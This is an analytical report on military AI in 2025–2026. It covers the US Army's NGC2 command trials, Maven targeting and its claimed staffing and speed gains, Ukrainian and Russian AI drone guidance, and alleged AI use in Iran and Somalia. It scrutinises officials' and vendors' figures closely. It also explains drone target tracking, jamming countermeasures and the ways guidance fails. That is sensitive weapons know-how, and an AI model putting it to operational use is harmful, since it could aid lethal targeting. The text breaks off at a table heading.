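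Much of the work in these pilots is ordinary data engineering. According to a December 2025 U.S. Army account, the AI includes models that the 4th Infantry Division trained to search sensor data and nominate targets for the commander, who decides whether to fire. If a fire mission gets faster, the cause may be the AI or just that nobody has to copy numbers between screens any more.

### From hand-held device to gun

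Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025) describes the older targeting process. An intelligence system passes a possible target to the division's strike cell, where staff vet it largely by hand. A second cell checks the airspace and picks the type of weapon. If it picks artillery, a third group chooses the unit with the best position and enough rounds, and that unit's fire direction centre prepares the mission for the gun.

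In February 2026 the 25th Infantry Division ran a fully digital fire mission during the exercise Lightning Surge 2. A forward observer identified a simulated target and sent its data from a hand-held device instead of reading coordinates over the radio. The target appeared on a shared map at the command post, where leaders checked it and approved the mission with a few clicks, according to Estrada (2026), in *In the Pacific, 25th ID Soldiers lead Army’s push*. A data platform also sent the report to the Artillery Execution Suite (AXS), the new fire-control application, which helped the fire direction centre calculate how to aim the gun. The centre then sent the mission to an M777 howitzer crew over private 5G, with satellite radio as a backup, and the crew fired.

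Sending a target's coordinates digitally, without retyping them, should prevent many mistakes. If soldiers copy the coordinates five times, with a 1% chance of error each time, about 5% of missions will contain an error. But a soldier who types in a grid reference may notice that it lies in the middle of a village. In the digital chain, an observer's mistake reaches the gun unchanged unless the people approving the mission catch it, and they may not look closely when approval takes only a few clicks.

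### Before-and-after times

Estrada and Bailey both describe the new process as faster, but neither gives a time for it. The most concrete comparison comes from the 4th Infantry Division's first exercise, Ivy Sting 1, in September 2025. During a rehearsal, soldiers spent more than two hours troubleshooting a problem with how the old artillery software, which entered service in 1995, counts days. Breaking Defense reported that a crew using AXS on the same day was online before it had finished digging in the howitzer's spades, the blades that hold the gun steady. Anduril, the defence technology company that leads the division's industry team, put the set-up time at under 30 seconds in a text that Soldier Systems republished.

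These times cover getting the software ready, not the time from spotting a target to hitting it. The old system took two hours because of one fault, so a fair comparison would need its usual set-up time. Still, artillery crews expect only seven or eight minutes in one place before an enemy fires back, so a system that sometimes needs two hours is a serious problem. Officials described the exercise as a validation rather than a stress test. The division fired at one target with each system and didn't have to choose between several units.

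Later claims are bolder but have less evidence behind them. Lockheed Martin's *Surging Ahead with Speed* credits AI and data integration with cutting the kill chain "from minutes to seconds" in the 25th Infantry Division's fourth exercise. The company leads that division's industry team. In November, Osborn (2026) wrote of "milliseconds", but the officers he interviewed gave no measured times. A howitzer shell takes roughly a minute to fly 20 km, so "milliseconds" could describe only the time taken to send a message between computers.

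The Army came closest to a controlled comparison in early 2025, when an armoured battalion tried an early version of NGC2 against an opposing force with traditional communications. Brigadier General Michael Kaloostian said the battalion had "a decisive advantage" with the new tools and was about equal to its opponents without them (*Early drops of new Army command software delight artillerists in drill*, Army Times, 2025). Testing the same battalion with and without the tools rules out the possibility that one unit was simply better. But a battalion that has planned its fight around one system will struggle for a while after losing it. Kaloostian also gave no figures for losses, targets hit or time taken.

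### The September 2025 memo

Ten days before the 4th Infantry Division's first live shot with AXS, Gabriele Chiulli, then chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed a memo on the security of its NGC2 prototype. According to Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the platform as "very high risk" because an adversary was likely to gain "persistent undetectable access". Particle's *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’* summarises the memo's findings that any authorised user could see all the data, that the system kept no log of what users did, and that several applications from outside companies had severe vulnerabilities.

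A shared data layer makes such faults worse. An enemy who captures a logged-in tablet from an artillery unit on an older system may learn only about artillery, but without access limits, a tablet on NGC2 could also expose supply levels, unit positions and target lists. Without logs, investigators couldn't work out what the enemy had read.

Collins (2025) reported that Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer, responded that the Army had worked with the developers to rank and mitigate the problems. According to Particle, he said they had fixed most of the problems within days or weeks, but one application still needed work. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, according to The Sunday Guardian. Palantir's statement doesn't address the complaint about other companies' applications.

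The Army's account is plausible, since access rules and activity logs are standard features that developers can often add quickly, but the public evidence that the repairs worked comes from the Army and its contractors. By August 2026 the Army had adopted continuous checks. Officials told Axios (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026) that every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before use, and that Army Cyber Command had assessed NGC2's defences alongside the exercises over the past year.

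### Ten days in the Mojave Desert

The trials grew steadily. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the 4th Infantry Division met 11 of 13 critical objectives in its third exercise, in December 2025, though some software wasn't ready. In the fourth, an Army howitzer crew fired at a target using Marine Corps data. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that this kind of exchange has historically been very difficult. In May 2026 the 25th Infantry Division used a single data platform to work from Hawaii, the US mainland and the Philippines at the same time.

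The biggest test came in July 2026 at Fort Irwin, California, where about 10,000 participants tried some 90 technologies against an opposing force over ten days. The U.S. Army (*Army leaders*, 2026) announced that NGC2 was "ready to scale", although Major General Patrick Ellis, commander of the 4th Infantry Division, called it "functional but not optimized".

A DefenseScoop reporter watched for four days and spoke to dozens of soldiers, officials and company staff for *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). Front-line troops found the live location tracking and some of the AI applications useful, but complained that hardware overheated, connections dropped fairly often and some applications didn't show all the data they needed. Soldiers cooled some antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. This is probably the most informative public account of the programme, because the reporter had no stake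 in the result and talked to the people using the equipment.

Exercises like this are better at exposing faults than at proving benefits. A computer that overheats at Fort Irwin will overheat in other deserts. Successes are harder to interpret because, although the opposing force can manoeuvre and jam, organisers decide when the fight starts and stops, and nobody dies if a command post goes silent. Ellis said in DVIDS's *Two Divisions team on NGC2 transformation* (2026) that company engineers were often "fixing the code in almost real time". This is a good way to develop software, but it means the trials tested the software with its developers' support. A division under attack might have neither the engineers on hand nor a connection to reach them.

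The Army also sets the objectives and announces whether it has met them. After Ivy Sting 1, Ellis said there was no single criterion for success or failure, and that the division had already met its success criteria by firing earlier than planned. A score of 11 out of 13 also depends on how hard the objectives were. To make the results easier to trust, the Army could choose the measures before an exercise, such as the time from sighting to impact and the share of missions with a wrong location, and have an outside test agency record them without the companies' engineers present.

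### The rollout in late 2026

In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead a common data layer for both divisions, with Palantir as its partner, under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion. Lockheed Martin, which had been developing a rival version, moved to installing the common one in the 25th Infantry Division. *US Army to Roll Out Next-Gen C2 to All Divisions* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Army plans to equip all 11 divisions within the five-year budget, at two or three a year.

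The first deliveries outside the two trial divisions were partial. In September, III Armored Corps in Texas began to receive the transport and infrastructure layers (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). The data and application layers, which contain most of the AI, will come later. I Corps, the Pacific-focused headquarters in Washington state, is to get all four layers, with software deliveries due to start in October.

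The corps commander, Lieutenant General Matt McFarlane, hopes to have NGC2 across the corps by the end of fiscal 2027, but said the pace depends on resources, which he said were not his responsibility (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million to build applications. In late 2026, NGC2 was a working prototype in two divisions, and its delivery elsewhere was incomplete.

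### Scarlet Dragon: 20 people against 2,000

The most widely repeated claim about AI and military staffing comes from Scarlet Dragon, an older series of exercises that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps has used since about 2020 to develop Maven Smart System. The exercises cover the whole process from finding targets to firing live rounds at them. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Probasco (2024) wrote that the corps had matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's US targeting cell, which many consider the most efficient in US military history. The corps did it with about 20 people, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

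Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one exercise in June 2023. The brief doesn't attribute quotations from these interviews, to protect the interviewees' privacy. It also cites no source or test data for the comparison and doesn't define "performance", which might mean targets per hour, speed, accuracy or a mix of these. The brief is about how the corps and its partners built the software, not how well it worked.

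The headcounts may not cover the same jobs. The 20 people sat in the targeting cell, but the 2003 figure, as worded, could include people who supported the cell from elsewhere. Counting the exercise staff the same way might add the analysts who prepared the intelligence, the technicians who kept the system running, and staff from the 21 or more companies that contributed software. The 2003 cell also had to deal with a real enemy and real civilians, and had to keep working beyond a single week. Twenty years of better satellites, networks and databases would have reduced the staff needed even without AI.

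The claim could still be true, since software that highlights images for analysts and carries a request through each approval could plausibly save a lot of labour. But no independent check of the ratio appears to be public, and the claim has become stronger as others have repeated it. Republic World's *US Army’s Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System* describes 20 soldiers "managing the same workload" as the 2,000, which goes further than Probasco did. The figure is best read as the corps' own estimate of a large saving, not as a hundredfold gain from AI.

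Army leaders also hoped the system would help firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, counting decisions to reject a target. If all 20 people in the cell did nothing but decide, and each target needed only one of them, each person would have 72 seconds per target.

Probasco's brief describes a more modest and believable case in which soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse when the weather changed, told the developers, and worked with them to improve it. This is a field example of the distribution shift that laboratory tests predict. The soldiers caught it because they used the software regularly and had the developers nearby.

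### Dynamic Front: agreement and accuracy

The US Army in Europe is planning its use of AI around the number of targets it expects in a large war. Nearly 2,000 US troops and almost 4,000 allied personnel took part in the Dynamic Front exercise in 2026, where soldiers tested an AI system the Army had built in-house to sort operational data. According to Dagens, Colonel Jeff Pickler, who commands one of the Army's multi-domain task forces, said the force might need to process "upwards of 1,500 targets a day", or more than one a minute around the clock.

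Pickler thinks the software's main advantage is memory. It can connect shipping activity, power cuts and supply deliveries described in thousands of reports, a task that might take analysts weeks. The software is still in beta, and analysts review its output at several stages. The goal is for AI and human assessments to agree in as many as 90% to 95% of cases across large sets of targets.

At 1,500 targets a day, 90% agreement leaves 150 disagreements, and 95% leaves 75. If an analyst needs ten minutes to settle each one, the work takes 12.5 to 25 hours a day, which a small team could manage. The disagreements are the easier part because the staff know which targets to check.

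Software can agree with an analyst and still be wrong, as when both mistake an inflatable decoy for a launcher. Suppose analysts correctly judge whether a possible target is real 90% of the time, and the software agrees with them 95% of the time. The software's own accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on who was right when they differed.

Rare targets make the figure even less informative. If only 1% of the objects in a test are launchers and the analysts label all of them correctly, software that never reports a launcher will still agree with them 99% of the time. Agreement can also rise because an analyst who sees the machine's answer first may simply accept it, so a unit could approach 95% as its staff became less careful. Testers would need to have analysts judge the targets before seeing the AI's answers, then compare both sets of answers with what was actually on the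 ground. Exercises are well suited to this because the organisers know where they put the decoys.

Britain has been testing a similar idea in ASGARD, a network that connects sensors, AI-assisted targeting software and weapons such as attack drones. The British Army took it to a NATO exercise in Estonia in May 2025, and the government treats it as an early step towards the digital targeting web it has promised for 2027. British officials have described the time needed for targeting decisions falling from hours to minutes. As with the American claims, the speed means little unless we know how many missions they timed and what share of targets the system got wrong.

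### Small computing nodes in the Pacific

A pilot at Special Operations Command Pacific began with the question of what troops need AI for, which the larger exercises mostly skip. Bala Selvam, a former Marine who became the command's chief technical officer in early 2025, found commanders buying software that didn't match their work. According to Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI*, he took away everyone's computers, put up whiteboards listing their tasks, and gave programs back only when people could explain what they wanted them for. This led to written procedures under which a commander might assign six of ten tasks to people and four to AI agents.

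In 2026 Selvam and Amazon's cloud business began designing small computing nodes for battalions, to replace larger ones that each serve a division. The smaller nodes should need less power and be harder to target. Defense One gives no performance measurements. Amazon sells such services to armed forces.

Low bandwidth and broken connections are a better reason for local nodes than distance, which is Selvam's main argument. The command's headquarters in Hawaii is 9,000 miles from its second-largest data centre, and he describes the race with China as a matter of milliseconds. But a signal in optical fibre covers 9,000 miles in less than a tenth of a second, and somebody reading an intelligence summary wouldn't notice the delay. The designers didn't fully allow for connection problems at first, because they assumed that troops would stay connected up to the start of a conflict and that most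 inference would happen in Amazon's cloud. Troops would then have had the least help once fighting began. Over the following months, the designers concluded that smaller models needing little power could do more of the work locally.

Army officials describe the same difficulty at lower levels. Colonel Chris Anderson, who manages the Army's data and AI projects, said that storage and computing hardly limit AI at the strategic level, but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story". Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's command-and-control modernisation, told DefenseScoop that supplying data and applications to higher headquarters is easier than getting the right radios and computers to small units. The Army's squad-level planner, AGAMOTTO, is still a laboratory project, so the units working in the hardest conditions are likely to be the last to get planning tools.

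## AI on board drones in Ukraine

Small Ukrainian units have used AI in combat since at least 2024. This is the largest known wartime use of AI at the lowest echelon. The AI usually runs on a circuit board smaller than a bar of soap, which fits on a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that a pilot steers by watching live video from its camera. Most FPV drones carry an explosive and crash into their target.

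### Why jamming created the demand

The pilot needs one radio link to send commands and another to receive video. A jammer drowns out one or both with strong noise on the same frequencies. For *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and US manufacturers. She reports that Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 m, and cover wide areas with larger, generator-powered ones. Ukrainian jammers also disrupt Ukrainian drones. Hills and buildings can block the signal too, especially once a drone descends towards its target.

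The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last few seconds, when the pilot has to steer most precisely. At 25 m/s, a drone takes 12 seconds to cross 300 m of jamming. In that time, a lorry driving at 10 m/s moves 120 m, so a drone that only holds its course can miss it. Terminal guidance solves this problem by steering the drone from on board.

### From selecting a target to hitting it

Manufacturers told CSIS that VGI-9 is one of the most widely used systems. The pilot enters a PIN before each mission, so an enemy who captures the drone can't use its targeting function. In flight, the screen shows how badly jamming is affecting the link. If the link starts to fail, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that keeps height, speed and direction constant until the drone leaves the jammed area. Near the target, the pilot finds it in an enlarged part of the picture and locks on. The software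 then flies the drone into the selected point. While the link lasts, the pilot can still adjust the aim, perhaps towards thinner armour.

In its simplest form, tracking means saving a small patch of the picture around the selected point and finding the best match for it in the next frame. If $T(x,y)$ is the brightness of each pixel in the saved patch and $I$ is the new frame, the software looks for the shift $(u,v)$ that makes this sum smallest:

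$$E(u,v) = \sum_{x,y}\left[I(x+u,\,y+v) - T(x,y)\right]^2$$

If the part of the picture that best matches the target lies to the right of centre, the autopilot turns right. The program doesn't need to identify the object, so it would follow a haystack as readily as a tank. Commercial modules add further software. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, uses one algorithm to track the target, another to fly the drone, and a neural network to keep updating the target's outline.

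### Tracking, recognising and searching

Tech Policy Press' *Military AI* points out that people often call a drone "autonomous" when it only follows pre-programmed steps. The table separates three abilities the word can cover.

| Ability | What the operator does | What the software does | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking a chosen target | Finds the target and locks on | Follows it and steers | Widely fielded |
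| Recognising a class of target | Chooses among marked objects | Marks tanks, lorries or people in the video | Routine as an aid to pilots; automatic attack mostly in trials |
| Searching without an operator | Sets an area before launch | Finds, selects and attacks | Claimed for a few drones |

ZIR is a Ukrainian module that recognises targets. Its makers trained it on publicly available images to distinguish infantry, civilian cars, minivans, lorries, artillery and tanks. They say it locks on from 1 km away. In mid-2026, Bondar and Mande wrote in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that target recognition and navigation aids were already routine in Ukraine.

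The main claim that a Ukrainian drone searches for its own targets concerns the Hornet, a long-range attack drone. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) reports that outside analysts told the BBC the Hornet can find and track targets by itself after launch. Nick Brown of Janes, a defence-information company, said Ukraine could launch hundreds towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto Russian military targets. If no operator confirms those targets, the Hornet fits the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Ukraine's defence ministry insists that a human decides on each strike, but that could be true even if a commander had chosen only the area.

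### Hit rates, prices and numbers

Nearly every published figure comes from someone with a reason to want it high.

| Claim | Figure | Who supplied it | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV success without guidance | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | Front-line operators | May want better equipment |
| Success with guidance | 70–80% | Officers and manufacturers | Sales, budgets and foreign aid |
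| Price of a guidance module | $50–100 | The Fourth Law | Sells the module |
| AI-enhanced drones ordered in 2024 | 10,000 of nearly 2 million | Bondar's study | None obvious, but may be an undercount |
| Successful AI-guided strikes, January to September 2026 | Up tenfold | Ukraine's defence ministry | Promotes its own programme |

CSIS summarises the gain as a rise from 10–20% to 70–80% and calls it a three- to fourfold gain, but those ranges imply a gain of 3.5 to eight times. For a skilled pilot, the gain would be 1.4 to 2.7 times.

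The 70–80% figure probably describes attacks in which the pilot locked on to a target, while the 10–15% figure refers to whole missions. Terminal guidance can't help a drone that crashes or gets lost before the pilot finds a target. If 40% of drones never get that far, even perfect guidance would produce hits from only 60% of launches. The first units to receive the modules may also have been better than average.

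Ukraine has good reason to buy AI modules for its drones even if they improve hit rates by only a small fraction of the advertised amount. If a drone costs $500 and hits 15% of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. A $100 module that raised the rate to 75% would cut this to $800. But the module would pay for itself at a hit rate of 18%, because it adds only a fifth to the drone's price.

A hit doesn't always destroy the target, though. Operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably strike a tank but not necessarily its weakest part.

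In September 2026 Ukraine ran its first large test of guidance modules under a single scenario. According to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to fly 2 km, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 m away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each of the seven companies had up to three attempts to score two hits. Six passed, and the organisers recommended their products for purchase.

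A system that hits with probability $p$ passes such a test with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$, or 84% if $p$ is 75%. Six passes out of seven therefore fit the claimed hit rate well. But if every system hit only 60% of the time, at least six of the seven would still pass about 23% of the time, so the result doesn't establish the hit rate. The announced test conditions also didn't include smoke, decoys or jamming.

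The total number in use is also uncertain. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. The ministry has since set a goal of putting it on all front-line drones, and LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) reports that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones. Yet *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026) reported in June that pilots still flew most drones. Those drones may still have used AI guidance in the last few seconds of flight, but the report suggests that full adoption was some way off. The ministry gave no number of strikes with its tenfold increase, so the rise could be from 100 to 1,000 or from 10,000 to 100,000.

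### How guidance fails

At 25 m/s, a drone that locks on from 500 m has to track its target for 20 seconds, or 600 frames at 30 frames a second. With a 0.1% chance of losing the target in each frame, it would keep the lock for the whole approach only 55% of the time. Tracking software usually updates its saved image patch of the target as the target grows in the picture. If part of a hedge beside a tank gets into the patch, later patches can include more of the hedge and less of the tank, until the drone is following the hedge. Smoke can have the same effect, or hide the target completely.

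Distance makes the problem worse. A camera with a 90-degree view captures a strip 1,000 m wide at a range of 500 m. If the picture is 640 pixels wide, a tank 7 m long covers about four and a half pixels. In a 1,920-pixel picture it covers about 13, though it may still look much like a lorry. The extra detail is one reason to replace the cheap analogue cameras on many FPV drones.

Ordinary cameras show very little at night. Thermal cameras help, but they cost more and usually have fewer pixels. CSIS lists night, fog, rain, snow and dense towns among the conditions that degrade target recognition. Bondar also describes inflatable tanks and false artillery positions as one of the most pressing challenges for target recognition, though elsewhere she credits AI with countering decoys. Both claims may be true for different decoys and different software. Tracking alone doesn't protect against decoys,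 because it will guide the drone into one if the pilot selects it.

Some software can search for a target again after losing it, but it then has to recognise the target instead of just following it, and may pick a similar vehicle nearby. If jamming has cut the link, the pilot can't correct the mistake. Both armies also drive Soviet-designed tanks, so identifying a T-72 correctly doesn't establish which army it belongs to. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone flying 200 km alone could go wrong on the way and threaten friendly forces or civilians. He expects to need operators for at least the medium term.

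### Interceptors and navigation without satellites

Interceptor drones have become one of the main uses of onboard AI. They chase Shaheds, the Iranian-designed long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Targeting is easier for the software in the air than on the ground, because a Shahed stands out against an empty sky and few civilian objects resemble it. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* reports that interceptors increasingly fly on by themselves once an operator has locked onto the Shahed.

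According to Mediafax's *Ce nu poate România reușește Ucraina*, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said one manufacturer's system automates 95% of the work of intercepting a Shahed drone, from launch to destruction. He said it had passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region. The operator watches the targets on a screen, picks one and orders the attack. The software then flies the interceptor to the area, recognises the Shahed and locks on.

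Russia has responded with faster, jet-powered drones. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports the success rate against them in September. That figure doesn't separate the contribution of AI from those of pilots, radar and faster interceptors.

A drone on a long flight also has to find its way when the enemy jams satellite navigation. It can estimate its movement from how the ground shifts between camera frames, but small errors add up. An error of 1% of the distance flown would put it 1 km off course after 100 km. To correct these errors, the drone compares the view below with stored satellite images and terrain data. Snow or large, similar-looking fields make matching harder.

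Ukrainian long-range drones use such methods to cross a strip of Russian jammers about 60 km wide, on routes that usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. But a drone that navigates well can't necessarily choose its own target. When Bondar studied the Lyutyi, the drone reportedly behind up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, pilots still flew most of its final approaches by hand.

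### Fibre-optic cable and other answers to jamming

Fibre-optic drones are the main alternative to AI for overcoming radio jamming. Each drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it that carries commands and video. Jamming has no effect on this link, and no radio signals give away the position of the drone or the pilot. The pilot also gets a clear picture until impact, even when the drone is behind a hill or inside a building. Russian units began using these drones widely in 2024, and Ukrainian units followed.

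A spool of fibre-optic cable weighs very roughly 1 kg per 10 km, so the drone can carry less explosive and turns more slowly. The cable can snag or snap, and its length limits the drone's range. Each drone also needs a pilot for the whole flight, so the cable does not ease Ukraine's shortage of soldiers. However, it preserves human control, because the pilot can still turn the drone away if a civilian car appears. With terminal guidance, the pilot loses that ability when the radio link drops.

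A skilled pilot attacking a dugout 8 km away may do best with a fibre-optic drone, while a unit short of trained pilots gains more from automatic guidance. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day.

Better radios are another way to counter jamming. RBC-Ukraine mentions modular FPV drones with changeable frequencies, and other drones hop between frequencies in flight or relay their signal through a second aircraft. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials* reports that drones from eight manufacturers attacked targets up to 25 km away under several kinds of jamming. However, each improvement in radios leads to new jammers, whereas jamming does not directly affect a camera.

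### Combat data for developers

Detectors need fresh images because both sides keep changing their vehicles and camouflage. Ukraine's Brave1 programme therefore opened the Dataroom, a secure environment built with Palantir, in January 2026. According to Military Times' *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (2026), the Dataroom's first purpose is to help developers train interceptors on real Russian aerial threats.

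The Brave1 Dataroom holds ordinary and thermal images of Shaheds and other aircraft, taken with different sensors, in varied weather and at different times of day. More than 100 companies had access by June, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. A related platform, Avengers Labs, lets Ukrainian and foreign companies train models on millions of labelled frames from combat flights. The ministry says such data makes recognition significantly more accurate, but it doesn't publish error rates.

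The defence ministry's Avengers team learned that small models for particular kinds of footage perform better than a single large one. It also keeps a separate test set that includes camouflaged tanks and tanks under anti-drone nets. These methods are sound, but the archive probably has little footage of terminal guidance working alone, because jamming cuts off the video as well as the control link. Fibre-optic drones could help fill this gap because their footage continues until impact.

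AI models can be updated quickly to recognise new weapons. The company behind Zvook, a network of microphones that uses AI to recognise drones and missiles by their sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new weapon to retrain its model. It then updates all the microphone stations remotely.

### Software that connects the drones

An FPV drone strike typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, somebody watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of around 400 types, so small units also need software to keep track of them. Most rely on Delta, which volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map. It shows enemy positions on phones and tablets, helps keep friendly drones out of one another's way and carries live video. AI within Delta ranks the video streams by how much activity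 they show, so that analysts spend less time on footage where nothing is happening.

Delta grew out of requests from front-line troops. *Defining Autonomy* contrasts this with US programmes, which usually begin with a grand concept at headquarters. The Ukrainians also had fewer old systems to connect. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told Hunder that he plans to have a single system recommend decisions at every level from front-line units to strategic command.

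### Russian systems

Russia's V2U is the strongest candidate for a drone that searches for and attacks targets by itself. Trench Art's *Russia's New V2U A.I. Drone Hunts Ukraine's Best Weapons* describes a propeller-driven aircraft about 1.2 m across that can fly for up to an hour at 60 km/h with a 2.9 kg warhead. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, reports that Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer powerful enough for AI recognition but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drones. Observers saw V2Us choose targets independently and fly in groups, apparently using painted markings to recognise one another. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system and has kept using it despite civilian casualties.

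The missing radio is good evidence that nobody steered the drone. It is weaker evidence of how the target was selected, since a drone that flies to stored coordinates doesn't need a radio either. Reports of the drone's behaviour are more useful for that question, but Ukraine supplied much of the evidence and has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as reckless.

In *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", but later state that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems. The first claim uses a stricter standard, which requires a drone to plan its own route and decide how to strike. A V2U that flies to a preset area and attacks the first vehicle it recognises would not meet that standard, but would still be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

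Russia has also been adding AI to its version of the Shahed. Ukrainian military sources first reported this in December 2024, according to Bondar's *Inside Russia's plan to build autonomous drone swarms*. Much of the hardware is ordinary commercial electronics. More than half of the 705 AI-related components that investigators identified in Russian drones came from companies based in the United States, as did 57% of the processors. Russia is also building software like Delta, called Svod, and its drone units already use Glaz/Groza, which civilians developed.

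### What wartime reports can show

Video can prove that a particular strike happened, but not how often drones hit, because each side chooses what to publish. A unit that hits with 15 of 100 drones can post as many strike videos as one that hits with 15 of 20. Video also rarely shows whether a pilot or the software was steering at the end of the flight.

Wreckage is more dependable for identifying parts, but one army usually controls access to it, and it contains no record of the drones that missed. Admissions that don't suit the speaker, such as pilots' low estimates of their own success, deserve extra weight. Purchases are also useful evidence, since both armies probably wouldn't keep buying fibre-optic drones, despite their weight and limited range, if terminal guidance had solved the problem of jamming.

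To measure the benefit of AI guidance properly, a unit would have to log every launch, including drones lost on the way, and turn the guidance on for a randomly chosen half of the launches. About 100 launches in each group would usually be enough to distinguish a 40% hit rate from a 60% one. Ukraine flies that many drones in a small part of a day, but few commanders would want to withhold a working system from half their launches.

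## AI-assisted targeting from headquarters in Somalia, Gaza and Iran

Headquarters use AI to find possible targets and rank them for people to approve. This comes earlier in the kill chain than terminal guidance, which steers a drone towards a target that a pilot has already found. The main American system for finding and ranking targets is Maven Smart System. US Central Command (Centcom), the theatre headquarters for the Middle East, used it in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

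### How Maven Smart System works

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the conflict monitor Airwars, describes two main parts of Maven. One is a set of detectors trained on images and video from drones, aircraft and satellites. The other is Palantir's display, which combines the detectors' results with radar data and written reports. The exact set-up is secret, but public descriptions and demonstrations suggest roughly the following sequence.

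Suppose Centcom's staff are looking for missile stores near a port. Satellites, drones and radars send in images and tracks, and detectors mark lorries, launchers and buildings. The software then puts those marks on one map with intercepted signals, intelligence reports and existing entries from target databases. Staff call this step fusion. Fusion saves a lot of searching, but it can make weak evidence look strong. For example, a new image of a building at the coordinates of an old database entry confirms that the building still stands, but not who uses it.

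An analyst can then type a question, such as whether anyone has reported missile deliveries to the site this month, and a language model searches the reports and writes a summary. If the staff nominate the site as a target, another program ranks the aircraft and missiles that could hit it. Intelligence officers and lawyers judge whether the target is lawful and who might be nearby, and a commander approves or rejects the strike. After the strike, the staff assess the damage from new images, which show damage to buildings much more clearly than casualties.

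The software can speed up every step, including those done by people. In 2024 a US targeting officer told Bloomberg that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Whether this is dangerous depends on how thoroughly other people have checked each target before it reaches him.

### What officials have confirmed

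Officials have confirmed less about AI in the Iran war than the press has reported. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, said his forces were using a "variety of advanced AI tools", according to O'Connor's Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Washington Post reported that AI helped them strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, makes the larger claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. Outsiders can't check this without a public list of strikes and the software used in each.

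The evidence about Claude, Anthropic's language model, is weaker. Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would offer Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies, so Centcom's staff could plausibly have had access to it. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that US forces had used Maven and Claude on the first day of the war to analyse intelligence, rank targets and provide coordinates. But he was relying on published reports, according to Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026), so his statement isn't independent confirmation.

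Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, describes talk that Claude was responsible for a strike on an Iranian school as speculation prompted by a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon a few days earlier. Summarising a report is very different from proposing a target, and even if Centcom used Claude throughout the war, public reports don't establish which it did for any particular strike.

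### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven's detectors reached Baledogle, a Somali air base that housed US special forces, in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. On 18 November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published a comparison of the two years before the detectors arrived with the two years after. Airwars tracks alleged US strikes largely through local reports of who died. The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), finds no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

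The first, second and fourth rows of the table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the full article. The third row and the last column are calculated by division.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
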